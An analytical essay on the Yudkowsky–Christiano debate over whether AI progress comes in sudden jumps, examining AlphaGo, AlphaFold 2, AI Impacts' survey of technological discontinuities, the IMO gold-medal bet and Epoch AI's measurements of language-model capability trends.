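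Christiano's other defence was that few people had been trying. MuZero was not designed to learn from so little data, and it did not hold the record on this benchmark even when it came out. SPR held it in late 2020. Combining SPR's training signal with MuZero's search was an obvious next step, and he thought academics had avoided it mainly because MuZero was hard to implement. If DeepMind had made a comparable effort and failed, he said, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress.

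The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought this defence had a weakness. He expected Yudkowsky to say that DeepMind saw learning from less data and measuring progress on games as important steps towards general AI, and that if it had still neglected this problem, a rich laboratory with the right goal could leave large gains for somebody else. Christiano doubted that learning Atari games in two hours was an interesting goal, even for researchers who cared about efficiency. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if the world-changing advance also came from an area that few people had worked on since a prototype two years earlier.

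DeepMind published a similar result almost immediately. Beth Barnes, another participant in the debates, heard from a friend there that researchers had tried the idea earlier, when they weren't focusing on efficiency, found that it didn't help, and then ignored it for a while. DeepMind's paper hardly mentioned efficiency on Atari games, which supports Christiano's claim that the company didn't care much about the benchmark. But the friend's account supports Ngo, since DeepMind had a useful idea and set it aside.

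Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether Yudkowsky really meant that a fourfold gain would refute Christiano. Yudkowsky said he had originally thought the gain was tenfold to a hundredfold, and that fourfold over two years was normal for software. Three weeks later he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", meaning that the outcome was somewhat more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. He blamed his mistake partly on choosing a result because it looked exciting, since such results tend to shrink when people check them.

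### A crowded centre or a neglected corner?

The argument about EfficientZero led Christiano to say how crowded he thought various fields were. From least to most crowded, his examples were:

1. the Atari benchmark that EfficientZero had improved
2. language modelling in 2016
3. computer vision in 2014
4. language modelling in 2021
5. computer vision in 2021

He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far beyond the end of this list. Even language modelling in 2021 was not very competitive by his standards, because it was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. Computer Go before AlphaGo presumably belongs near the top of the list.

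Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on the decisive research being in the mainstream, rather than "in a weird corner" whose methods had recently been less profitable than others. Christiano agreed that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He added that a neglected method would not have to be the most profitable one, because coming within a factor of four of the best method on tasks people cared about would already attract plenty of money from investors hoping for more.

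He also said that a single large application of AI would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field, provided that both the field and the application were the right size. For instance, he would have been truly surprised if the EfficientZero paper had turned out to be crucial for making robots work. A DeepMind demonstration that created perhaps ten times as much value as DeepMind had spent on research would also count against his view. AlphaFold 2 may come closest to this, but nobody has a good estimate of its economic value.

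He also expected jumps to get smaller over time. He said that within a few years, he would be very surprised by a clever innovation that improved results as much as a fourfold increase in computing. This prediction was easier to test than his explanation of Go, which depended on judging in hindsight how neglected the field had been.

Yudkowsky objected that if a jump on the Atari benchmark meant little because nobody was making money from it, then the smooth graphs of other AI benchmarks should mean little too, since most of those had not been profitable either. Christiano replied that most things people work on a lot do improve gradually. Yudkowsky's objection still has some force, because chess programs were never worth much money, yet their record is one of the better pieces of evidence for Christiano. It supports his generalisation that fields improve smoothly when many people work on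 them, but not his separate claim that money attracts those people.

### Who could claim to have been right?

Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano's essay persuaded the same sort of people who had accepted Hanson's arguments in 2008, and that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had caught them unprepared. Christiano found this exasperating. He thought predictions based on Yudkowsky's views would have done badly between 2015 and 2020, and said that anyone who wanted credit for future surprises had to "say something in advance" about them.

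Neither man could point to a good record of predictions about Go. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had publicly predicted that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend, and Christiano said he would have to search his old comments. But Yudkowsky had admitted in 2017 that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against its progress. He explained that the outcome was even more extreme than his own position, and so even further from Hanson's. That is a fair point against Hanson, but it is not a successful prediction, and it doesn't help much against Christiano, who had never defended Hanson's view of AI.

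Yudkowsky also said he didn't remember AI researchers announcing a year before AlphaGo that they were about to beat the professionals. He was right about the field as a whole, although the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita's 2011 forecast was off by only a year.

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, preferably in AI. Cotra proposed choosing a set of benchmarks and betting on how many would break upwards from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky hesitated because he expected both of them to make short-term forecasts from the same graphs, leaving them nothing to bet on. He also worried that researchers would keep benchmark scores on trend by aiming at the benchmarks, even if the scores no longer measured what people cared about. Christiano replied that he could accept a disagreement with no testable consequences before the end, but that Yudkowsky should then stop claiming that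 events had supported him.

Yudkowsky thought the two views should be tested over a long series of events. Even if progress is sometimes abrupt, almost every week will be uneventful, so Christiano should win a little credit most of the time and Yudkowsky should win a lot of it back "once every year or two". For example, suppose Christiano gives a 1% chance to a major jump in any given week and Yudkowsky gives 3%. An uneventful week improves the odds in favour of Christiano's view by about 2%, because 0.99/0.97 is roughly 1.02. A jump cuts those odds to a third, and it takes about 54 uneventful weeks to offset that.

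This is a reasonable way to keep score, but it only works if both people state their probabilities beforehand and agree on what counts as a jump. They had done neither for AlphaGo or AlphaFold 2, so Yudkowsky can't claim much credit from those two systems, however far ahead of trend they were, and Christiano can't claim much for explaining them afterwards.

They did give probabilities for a few later events, including an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Yudkowsky thought such a proof could easily come before AI had much effect on the economy. He gave it about a 65% chance of coming before the world ended if the end was a long way off, or 40% if the end was only about five years away. Christiano gave it a one in three chance of coming before world output was growing by 7% a year. The result could favor one view over the other only slightly, because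 Yudkowsky's probability was at most twice Christiano's and Christiano said that a proof would not surprise him much.

Christiano also predicted that competitors would erode the high profit margins of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. Yudkowsky had remarked in 2021 that Nvidia's margins looked odd if Christiano was right, given how much money was at stake. Nvidia's success shows that one company can keep a large lead for years in a market that many others badly want to enter, though it has no direct bearing on how suddenly AI will improve.

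### Carl Shulman and Scott Alexander

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked why the history of ships and bridges should affect anyone's expectations about AI. He argued that the length of bridges doesn't affect whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that reasons as well as a scientist without needing enormous computers.

Carl Shulman, another researcher who studies the future of AI, replied that the history is evidence about how ideas are distributed. Thousands or millions of people have explored a vast range of technologies, including computer science, and progress has mostly come from many small contributions that average out. An algorithm that produced an unprecedented leap without worse predecessors would be a rare exception. Shulman already expected progress to accelerate wildly as AI improved its own hardware and software, and he said that expecting such an algorithm to appear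 at the same time would add a "separate, additional miracle".

He also thought famous milestones were more likely than ordinary progress to fall within a jump. Suppose a program gains 10 points a year for nine years and 60 points in one exceptional year. That year is a tenth of the period but contributes 60 of the 150 points, so a milestone placed at random on the scale has a 40% chance of falling in it. Defeating a professional at Go was such a milestone. People who collect examples of progress by recalling famous victories will therefore find more jumps than people who look at every year, even if nobody exaggerates. Shulman still expected AI to cross most milestones without an unusual jump.

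Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the appeal to past technologies. He imagined Shulman and Christiano near the dawn of humanity, measuring how much other animals had benefited from earlier adaptations and concluding that nothing extraordinary was about to happen. Cotra mentioned that Shulman was more worried about an AI catastrophe than Christiano was, so Shulman's belief in gradual progress did not reflect general optimism.

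Alexander, reviewing the debate on Astral Codex Ten in 2022, wrote that AlphaGo "really was a discontinuous improvement on previous Go engines", and said the same of AlphaFold. He gave no measurements, and the description suits AlphaGo Zero better than the version that beat Fan Hui. He also didn't think these examples decided much, and compared the exchange to a game of tennis in which each side could keep naming technologies that had developed at the speed it expected.

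A comment on his essay made a better case for taking AlphaGo seriously even if it was on trend. Branwen argued that a technology usually improves quickly and then slows down, so a long trend continues only if people keep finding new methods. Programs that used Monte Carlo tree search without neural networks had stalled well below the best human players. AlphaGo may have returned Go programs to their earlier trend, but the trend didn't guarantee that anyone would find the method in time. Alexander thought this was a good point about who deserves credit for progress, but that it didn't undermine Christiano's claim that progress is gradual and predictable.

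Alexander mainly criticized Yudkowsky's account of how AI would get from current systems to overwhelming ones. Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code, was already making AI research a little easier. Christiano could assume that each later system would help somewhat more, while Yudkowsky had to assume large gaps in which better technology brought no further benefit until a system appeared that could do everything. Alexander saw no particular evidence for such gaps. He suspected that in many laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems, which suggests that an AI could do two thirds of the research without being able to do all of it.

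Under the heading "And The Winner Is…", Astral Codex Ten summarised other people's opinions as "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's prediction about the doubling of world output a 69% chance, about four points lower than before the debate. In a reader's small survey, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). The survey doesn't really fit the verdict, since a median of 7 is on Yudkowsky's side of the scale.

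## Which baseline should decide whether something was a jump?

The best baseline depends on what people want to learn. To judge how much warning they would have had, they should compare each system with every earlier one, whatever it cost, and measure its lead in calendar years. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 were far ahead of trend, AlphaGo Fan was a few years ahead, and AlphaZero was about on trend in chess. To judge whether a similar jump could happen in a field that is already well funded, they should hold effort and computing power fixed. The leads in Go and protein structure prediction then shrink and become much harder to measure.

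### The measure and the period

AlphaGo Fan was four or five years ahead of trend by DeepMind's Elo ratings but on trend by computer-go.info's scale, which is based on professional ranks. In chess, leaving out draws raises AlphaZero's lead from about one year to about six.

For proteins, the alternative to GDT is some measure of usefulness, such as the number of difficult X-ray data sets that a predicted structure helps to solve. In the small test of RoseTTAFold, that number went from zero to four. This can't be expressed as years ahead of trend, because the formula would divide by the earlier rate of progress, which was zero. AI Impacts treats such cases separately, since every measure that starts at zero must rise above zero at some point. It also notes that this happens more often with narrow measures than with broad ones, just as the first scooter of a new kind is a more common event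 than the first scooter of any kind.

The choice of baseline period matters even more than the choice of measure. AlphaFold 2 was two or three years ahead of the trend if the trend is based on the pace set by the first AlphaFold, and 26 years ahead if it is based on progress from 2006 to 2016. This is partly because of how the trend is calculated. AI Impacts (2019) takes the average progress between the first and last points of a chosen period, without fitting a line through the points in between, so the result depends heavily on the first year chosen. AI Impacts also reconsiders the trend at each new data point, so several surprisingly fast years can become the new trend.

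A sensible compromise is to base the trend on the latest period in which a field's main methods were already working, provided it is long enough to average out a single good or bad year. For proteins this means roughly 2012 to 2016, and for Go it means the years after Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006. But two or three rounds of CASP make a short trend, so it should not be very surprising if the next result is a few years ahead of it or behind it.

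### Years, effort or computing

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed how to measure progress in AI, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing needed for a chosen task falls, or how quickly results improve when resources are fixed. Yudkowsky thought the first would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

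OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* contains a graph of the first kind, which tracks the computing needed to train a neural network to recognise images as well as AlexNet, the system that made deep learning famous in 2012. The requirement halved about every 16 months and fell by a factor of 44 overall, while cheaper hardware alone would have cut the cost by a factor of 11. A company can't produce a jump on this graph by spending more, because the graph records only the least computing needed.

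A similar graph for Go might make AlphaGo Zero look more abrupt. Without search, its network played nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan had with thousands of simulations per move, so the computing needed during a game had fallen by a factor of thousands in two years. But training took several hundred times more computing, so how abrupt AlphaGo Zero looks depends on whether the graph counts training.

Many people adjust for computing by subtracting its contribution from a program's gain, as Christiano did. This can count the same hardware twice, because the old trends already included a lot of hardware progress. Grace found in 2013 that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware in the six areas she studied. Suppose programs gain 200 points a year, of which 100 come from faster machines. Two years later, a new program runs on a cluster that accounts for 600 points. The trend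 already included 200 of those, so only the other 400 should be subtracted from the program's lead over the trend.

According to Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts' list of research projects named Go ratings adjusted for hardware as a "particularly important" case to check.

Adjusting for effort changes the meaning of the result as well as its size. In a discussion of another essay by Sempere, one reader argued that AlphaGo was a jump in investment, and that such jumps should be kept separate from jumps in technology because people can tell from budgets whether a jump in investment is likely. The distinction helps with forecasting, but an unannounced jump in investment still surprises outsiders, and the people it affects get no extra time to prepare just because money caused it.

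### The prototype or the finished system

Christiano treated the first AlphaGo as a prototype and used AlphaGo Zero instead, because he preferred to look at "actual progress after the dust settles". This made his own case harder and raised the lead in Go from four or five years to more than ten. For proteins, the first AlphaFold was less than two years ahead of the earlier pace, and AlphaFold 2 was about eight years ahead.

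A prototype can also make a new method look worse than it is. Constantin describes Giraffe, a chess program that Matthew Lai built at Imperial College London in 2015 using deep learning. It was about as strong as the chess engines of the late 1990s. Judging neural networks by Giraffe would have suggested that they were nearly twenty years behind, but AlphaZero beat the best conventional engine in 2017.

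The finished system gives a better idea of what a method can do. But nobody knows when a system is finished, and each extra year of waiting adds ordinary progress and more spending to the result. Judging by the finished system also ignores the warning people got from the prototype. The first public result therefore matters more for deciding how much warning there was, even if it is the smaller jump.

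### Where does the field end?

Whether AlphaZero looks like a jump can also depend on which programs are included in the comparison. It was about on trend for chess programs as a whole, but programs built on deep networks improved as much in the two years from Giraffe to AlphaZero as conventional engines had in nearly twenty.

This is a problem for Christiano's claim that jumps happen mostly in uncrowded fields. A reader of the 2021 debates objected that the claim's predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. Few people were trying to build aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded, but more were working on flight if balloons and airships count. If a small group built an overwhelmingly powerful AI using some new technology X, a defender of Christiano could say afterwards that AI was crowded but technology X was not, so the jump happened as the theory predicts.

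Christiano replied by measuring progress on a task rather than progress in a single technique. He would be surprised if an obscure technology suddenly overtook the best existing methods at something many people cared about, even something as broad as making money. He accepted that this sometimes happens, but thought it accounted for a minority of progress. He also pointed out that the argument about technology X applies equally to solar panels, rockets and semiconductors, so if it were a good reason to expect jumps, their histories should be full of them.

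He expected a new technology to start out worse than the old one and gradually catch up. In a large field, people notice and invest well before it does, so anyone watching can see the gap narrow. In his view, the technologies that still seem to appear suddenly mostly come from big private projects that are kept quiet for a while. AlphaGo fits this description, because DeepMind's staff had watched it improve from version to version and everyone else saw only a single result.

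The reply deals with the simplest version of the objection, because it rules out calling a field uncrowded just because the winning method was unusual. But how crowded a field is also depends on how the task is defined. AlphaFold 2 made a large jump in accuracy among the specialists, perhaps a few hundred, who worked on predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. If the task is finding the structure by any means, its competitors also include all the laboratories that measure structures with X-rays. Those laboratories were already that accurate, so accuracy hardly jumped, though the time and cost per protein fell abruptly.

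Widening the boundary can make progress look more sudden, even though jumps in narrow subfields might seem likely to average out. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes one such case. Passenger ships had been crossing the Atlantic a little faster each decade for about eighty years. Planes were also improving steadily, but until 1919 none could fly far enough to cross nonstop. The first one that did was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, which put it 351 years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. If the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead.

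People who followed the speed and range of planes could have seen the jump coming, but shipping records alone gave no warning. Christiano's two curves both existed in this case, but the curve for planes did not appear on the graph of Atlantic crossings until it was already far above the curve for ships.

### How the verdicts change

The table gives each system's lead in years ahead of trend.

| Baseline | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero in chess | AlphaFold 2 |
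| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual score, from the last record before DeepMind entered | 4–5 | 12–14 | 0–1 | 8 |
| Another measure | 0 (professional ranks) | 9 (handicap stones) | 6 (draws left out) | No earlier record of usefulness |
| Slowest plausible pace | 10 | 26 | 2–5 | 26 |
| Extra computing deducted | 0–4 | 7–12 | No good estimate | 3 |
| Only programs built on deep networks | Too little history | Half a year behind | More than 15 | 2–3 |

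Some of these figures are much rougher than others. The deduction for AlphaFold 2 assumes that computing explains 10 of the 27 points it gained over the first AlphaFold. The range for AlphaGo Fan is wide because, on a single graphics chip, the program was only about one stone better than its rivals. The figure for deep networks in chess counts the years conventional engines had needed, since Giraffe and the few similar programs were too recent to have a trend of their own.

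Every system in the table can be a jump or close to the trend, depending on the row. Two rows are weaker baselines than the others, because the slowest pace relies on periods of stagnation and the narrowest field has hardly any history. Without them, AlphaGo Zero is at least seven years ahead of the trend, AlphaGo Fan is at most five years ahead, and AlphaFold 2 is between three and eight years ahead. AlphaZero's lead in chess is small unless one ignores draws. The order of the four systems is therefore more reliable than any of the individual figures.

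### Finding a smooth line afterwards

Yudkowsky argued that people looking back can always find some step that was "continuous on some level", but that this doesn't help those who had to live through the event without knowing which step to watch.

Scott Alexander gives a numerical version of this argument on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about an improved benchmark score, and in the year it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Researchers later work out the right measure and correctly find that IQ had tripled every year, but nobody could have drawn that graph before society changed.

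Yudkowsky suspected that stones were a "hindsightful metric" of this kind, but Christiano's graph dated from 2014, and he took the trend from Grace's report of December 2013. Both the unit and the rate of progress had therefore been published almost two years before AlphaGo played Fan Hui.

Other parts of Christiano's calculation were not fixed beforehand. He took the conversion rate of 230 Elo points per stone from DeepMind's 2016 paper, though he said he didn't totally believe it. After the event, he also decided to deduct a stone for AlphaGo's extra computing, which helped his case, and to judge DeepMind by AlphaGo Zero, which hurt it. His answer therefore supports the trend line, but it isn't evidence that he would have made the same adjustments beforehand.

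The general idea of adjusting for resources predates the news about AlphaGo. *Modeling progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) suggested ways to account for faster hardware and for the human work that goes into a system. It appeared in December 2015, the month before DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so Brundage did not invent the adjustment to explain AlphaGo away. However, he had not applied it to Go programs in advance.

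Hindsight can also make progress look faster than it was. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* gives an example from Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. In recent competitions, programs for this problem had improved by 5–15% a year. Surveys that tested old and new programs on problems chosen afterwards found much faster progress. We would expect this difference if people tend to remember the problems that today's programs are good at.

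People looking for jumps also have many measures to choose from. Another reader of Sempere's essay argued that GPT-3 might be on trend at predicting text but be a jump in reasoning, writing or programming, and that a jump in any ability of strategic importance would matter. This is true, but counting a jump in any ability makes jumps easy to find. If somebody checks 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of showing a jump through noise alone, the chance of finding at least one is 64%.

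A more radical criticism is that the baseline should include only what the people who had to react could have known, and that smoothness on a graph is the wrong test. One reader asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. European ships had improved gradually for centuries, but the Aztecs had no way of following this and saw only the result. For AlphaGo, this baseline would include the published ratings and the papers on neural networks, but not DeepMind's internal tests.

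### Fixing the baseline in advance

Someone who wanted to avoid these arguments would have to write the baseline down before the result. It would need to state:

- the measure and the test conditions, such as the time per move and the opponents
- the records and years that set the pace, and whether the line is straight or exponential
- how far ahead of the line a result must be to count as a jump
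- how much computing, money and staff a project may use, or that there is no limit
- whether the first public version counts or the best one by a certain date
- which systems belong to the field

In January 2015, for example, two people could have bet on whether Go programs would make a jump. They could have used the highest rating of any program on any hardware, assumed a gain of 230 points a year, and counted anything more than three years ahead of that trend as a jump. AlphaGo Fan would have settled the bet in favour of a jump before the end of the year. If they had limited the hardware to one graphics chip, the same program would have been roughly on trend and the other person would have won. Neither rule is wrong, but the hardware limit changes the question from whether the world can be surprised to whether somebody has found a much better method.

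Rules written in advance can still exclude a result they were meant to count. From early 2019, forecasters on Metaculus gave a better than 80% chance to a breakthrough in protein structure prediction by 2031. AlphaFold 2, released in 2020, did not meet the question's strict definition, although almost everyone in the field considered it a breakthrough. Naming a judge for near misses would help, or using several measures and agreeing on how to combine them.

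In his analysis of AlphaGo, Brundage made the related proposal that researchers regularly publish forecasts for different levels of effort, data and hardware. A forecast for Go might have read "one stone a year for a hobbyist, and several more if a company assigns 20 people and a thousand processors". He thought that without such forecasts, breakthroughs would seem more surprising than they should.

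### Counting the fields that did not jump

Even with a good baseline for each case, a list of jumps says little about how common jumps are. Suppose that on a smooth view of progress, any given field has a 10% chance of containing a jump, and that on a jumpy view the chance is 30%. Somebody then names three fields that jumped. Each is three times as likely on the jumpy view, so together they seem to favour it by

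(0.3 / 0.1)³ = 27 to 1.

Now suppose that these three were the only jumps among 30 fields. The other 27 are evidence too. A field without a jump has a probability of 0.7 on the jumpy view and 0.9 on the smooth one, so each multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The total becomes

27 × (0.7 / 0.9)²⁷ ≈ 0.03,

which favours the smooth view by about 33 to 1. The same three jumps have gone from strong evidence for one view to strong evidence for the other, and nobody has misreported anything. About 13 fields without a jump are enough to cancel the three with one.

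The DeepMind systems are weaker evidence for the jumpy view than three separate jumps would be. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero belong to the same field, so they count once, and chess had no clear jump. If Go and proteins count as jumps, each multiplies the odds by 3 and chess multiplies them by 0.78, which gives about 7 to 1 in favour of the jumpy view. Eight more fields without jumps would cancel this. Few people could name eight from memory, because hardly anyone writes about a year in which speech recognition or machine translation improved by the usual amount.

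The choice of examples can also favour the smooth view. Yudkowsky complained that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industries that have them. Christiano denied picking his examples by hand and said he had looked at all the cases he could find. He added that nobody seemed able to offer many technologies that behaved as Yudkowsky expected AI to. The calculation also treats every field as equally relevant. If AI research resembles computer Go much more than it resembles shipbuilding, a jump in Go should count for more than smooth progress in shipbuilding.

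### AI Impacts' survey

AI Impacts made the most systematic attempt to count jumps across the history of technology. It collected around 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on its website, and searching for images of graphs with abrupt rises. From these it investigated about 21 areas of technology and 38 trends, including the heights of buildings, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the temperatures at which materials become superconductors. It then measured each new record against its trend and judged which jumps were robust.

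| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Robust jumps | Robust jumps of 100 years or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |
| Events responsible | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

There are more jumps than events because one event can break several trends. The ten largest robust events were the *Great Eastern*, nuclear weapons, the first non-stop Atlantic flight, an Egyptian pyramid, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a new superconductor.

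According to AI Impacts, robust jumps of more than a century made up 1.4% of new records on an average trend but 14% of its total progress. This somewhat supports Christiano, since 86% of the progress came in other ways even in a collection chosen for its jumps. It also fits Shulman's point about famous milestones.

The number of jumps varied greatly with the kind of measure. Sixteen of the trends tracked product features, such as the size of ships, that are useful but not the whole point of the product. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. A builder can push one feature to an extreme by neglecting others. The *Great Eastern* was enormous, but its owners never filled its holds. Elo comes closer to measuring what a Go program is for, so a jump in it is harder to dismiss. GDT is further from what biologists ultimately want, but they can't easily raise it at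 the expense of something more useful.

Grace also found that jumps tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1986, for example, physicists discovered a superconductor that was 26 years ahead of the trend. A related material the next year was 140 years ahead, and progress sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Computer Go followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. AlphaGo Fan was a few years early, and its successors improved about seven times as fast as earlier programs. A modest jump may therefore be a warning that larger ones will follow soon.

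AI Impacts found a robust jump of at least a century in 12 of 38 trends (32%), but that share is only an upper limit because it went looking for jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to estimate the rate for all technology from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%.

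Sempere's sample is less selective but his judgements were quicker, since he mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia article. Eight of his technologies were also in AI Impacts' survey. He thought a big jump was plausible in seven of them, whereas AI Impacts found jumps in only three. The 8% and the 32% are close to the rates for the smooth and jumpy views in the calculation above, so the way people choose their cases could by itself produce a disagreement of that size.

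AI Impacts' thresholds are also a poor fit for AI, because they are set in years of progress, and in a field that grows tenfold every year, a lead of even two years is a factor of a hundred. In the discussion of Sempere's essay, a reader imagined that the United States had secretly spent a trillion dollars on an AI project when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Computing for AI was then growing so fast that a project 10,000 times as large would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. It would have astonished everyone, but AI Impacts would not have counted it as a jump.

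Only two of the 38 trends were about AI. Neither the chess ratings nor the results of the main image recognition contest contained a jump of ten years, although the contest had existed for only two years before AlexNet won it. Grace notes that the survey left open whether trends have fewer jumps when more people are working directly to improve them. Christiano's argument about crowded fields depends on the answer. Jumps were more common in secondary features, which is weak evidence that he is right, since people usually put more effort into a product's main purpose, but AI Impacts did not measure effort.

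## Do crowded and well-funded fields of AI also jump?

Since the 2021 debates, language models have become one of the most heavily funded technologies in the world, and none has been as far ahead of its trend as AlphaGo Zero was in Go, as Christiano's explanation predicts. But their progress has been uneven. The first reasoning models brought about nine months of progress at once, and the pace then more than doubled. In 2026 one model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, and progress in Anthropic's models may have sped up again since late 2025. Protein prediction also attracted more people after 2020, but experimental error soon limited its scores, so language models are the better test.

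### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six hard problems over two days, each worth up to seven points. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano each gave a probability that an AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025. Christiano (2022) set out the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to be built before the contest and earn a gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contestants' time limits. Yudkowsky gave this at least 16% and Christiano 8%, about the same as forecasters on Metaculus. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

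Yudkowsky and Christiano scored the bet in bits of credibility. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit, and no gold would earn Christiano log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. So after a gold, somebody who had trusted both men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. A reader thought this was far too large a change for a question neither man had studied for long, and Christiano agreed.

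Christiano also wrote that a gold might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on smooth scaling. Given his overall 8% chance of a gold, those figures imply that he put the chance at about 13% if takeoff was going to be abrupt and 6% if it wasn't.

However, Christiano didn't think the bet tested his main argument, because theorem proving was not a crowded field. It had attracted little investment and had no trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky replied that he had first named several outcomes that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until right before the world ended.

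DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2024. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed rules on the prediction site Manifold, under the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it had four and a half hours for each day's problems. It would get no partial credit, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one.

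In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold, according to the announcement quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Google also reached gold level. Both systems solved five problems and missed the sixth, so the outcome Christiano had given 4% did not happen. He conceded the main bet, and Manifold settled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* as yes on 9 December.

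Before the contest, Christiano had written that public progress in mathematics since 2021 was "near the 90th percentile" of what he had expected. He attributed some of his original error to overestimating how hard tasks are in a field he knew well. His first reaction in 2021 had been that a gold was much more than five years away, but within a week he looked at old problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate of the probability.

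The date of the gold medal favours Yudkowsky, but how AI won it fits Christiano's view fairly well. AI went from silver to gold in a year, and OpenAI won with a language model, from the best-funded part of AI. Christiano's argument relied on this crowded field, but he underestimated it. He had thought that a traditional theorem prover might get lucky in an easy year, and that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

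### A step and a steeper slope

Much more money has gone into language models since then. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

Epoch AI tracks the results with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale because models soon reach the maximum on any single test. That scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, 13 points more than the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released three months later. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until another model overtook it in February 2024. The lead has changed 17 times since then, The Decoder reports, and the typical leader has stayed on top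 for about seven weeks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of ability and checking how well each predicted the next six months. On three measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

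The fourth measure, based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their training on such conditions. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and so reward a model for correct ones. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

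Using data up to August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that ordinary models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line started 4.7 points above the old one, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026, the best model was almost three years ahead of the old trend. The initial jump accounts for only a quarter of that lead, and the faster pace since then accounts for the rest.

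AI Impacts' formula gives a similar result for individual models. This table compares a selection of record-setters with the previous record.

| Model | Release | Gain in points | Earlier pace (points a year) | Months ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 6.6 | 6 | 10 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0 | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.5 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.8 | 14 | 1 |
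| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.2 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.8 | 14 | −1 |

The scores are uncertain by about plus or minus three points, or two to three months at the newer pace of 14 points a year, so only o1-mini clearly stands out. But nobody could have known the newer pace in December 2024, and by the old pace o1 was also nine months ahead. Companies now release models more often, which makes each gain smaller, but the last column corrects for this by subtracting the time since the previous record.

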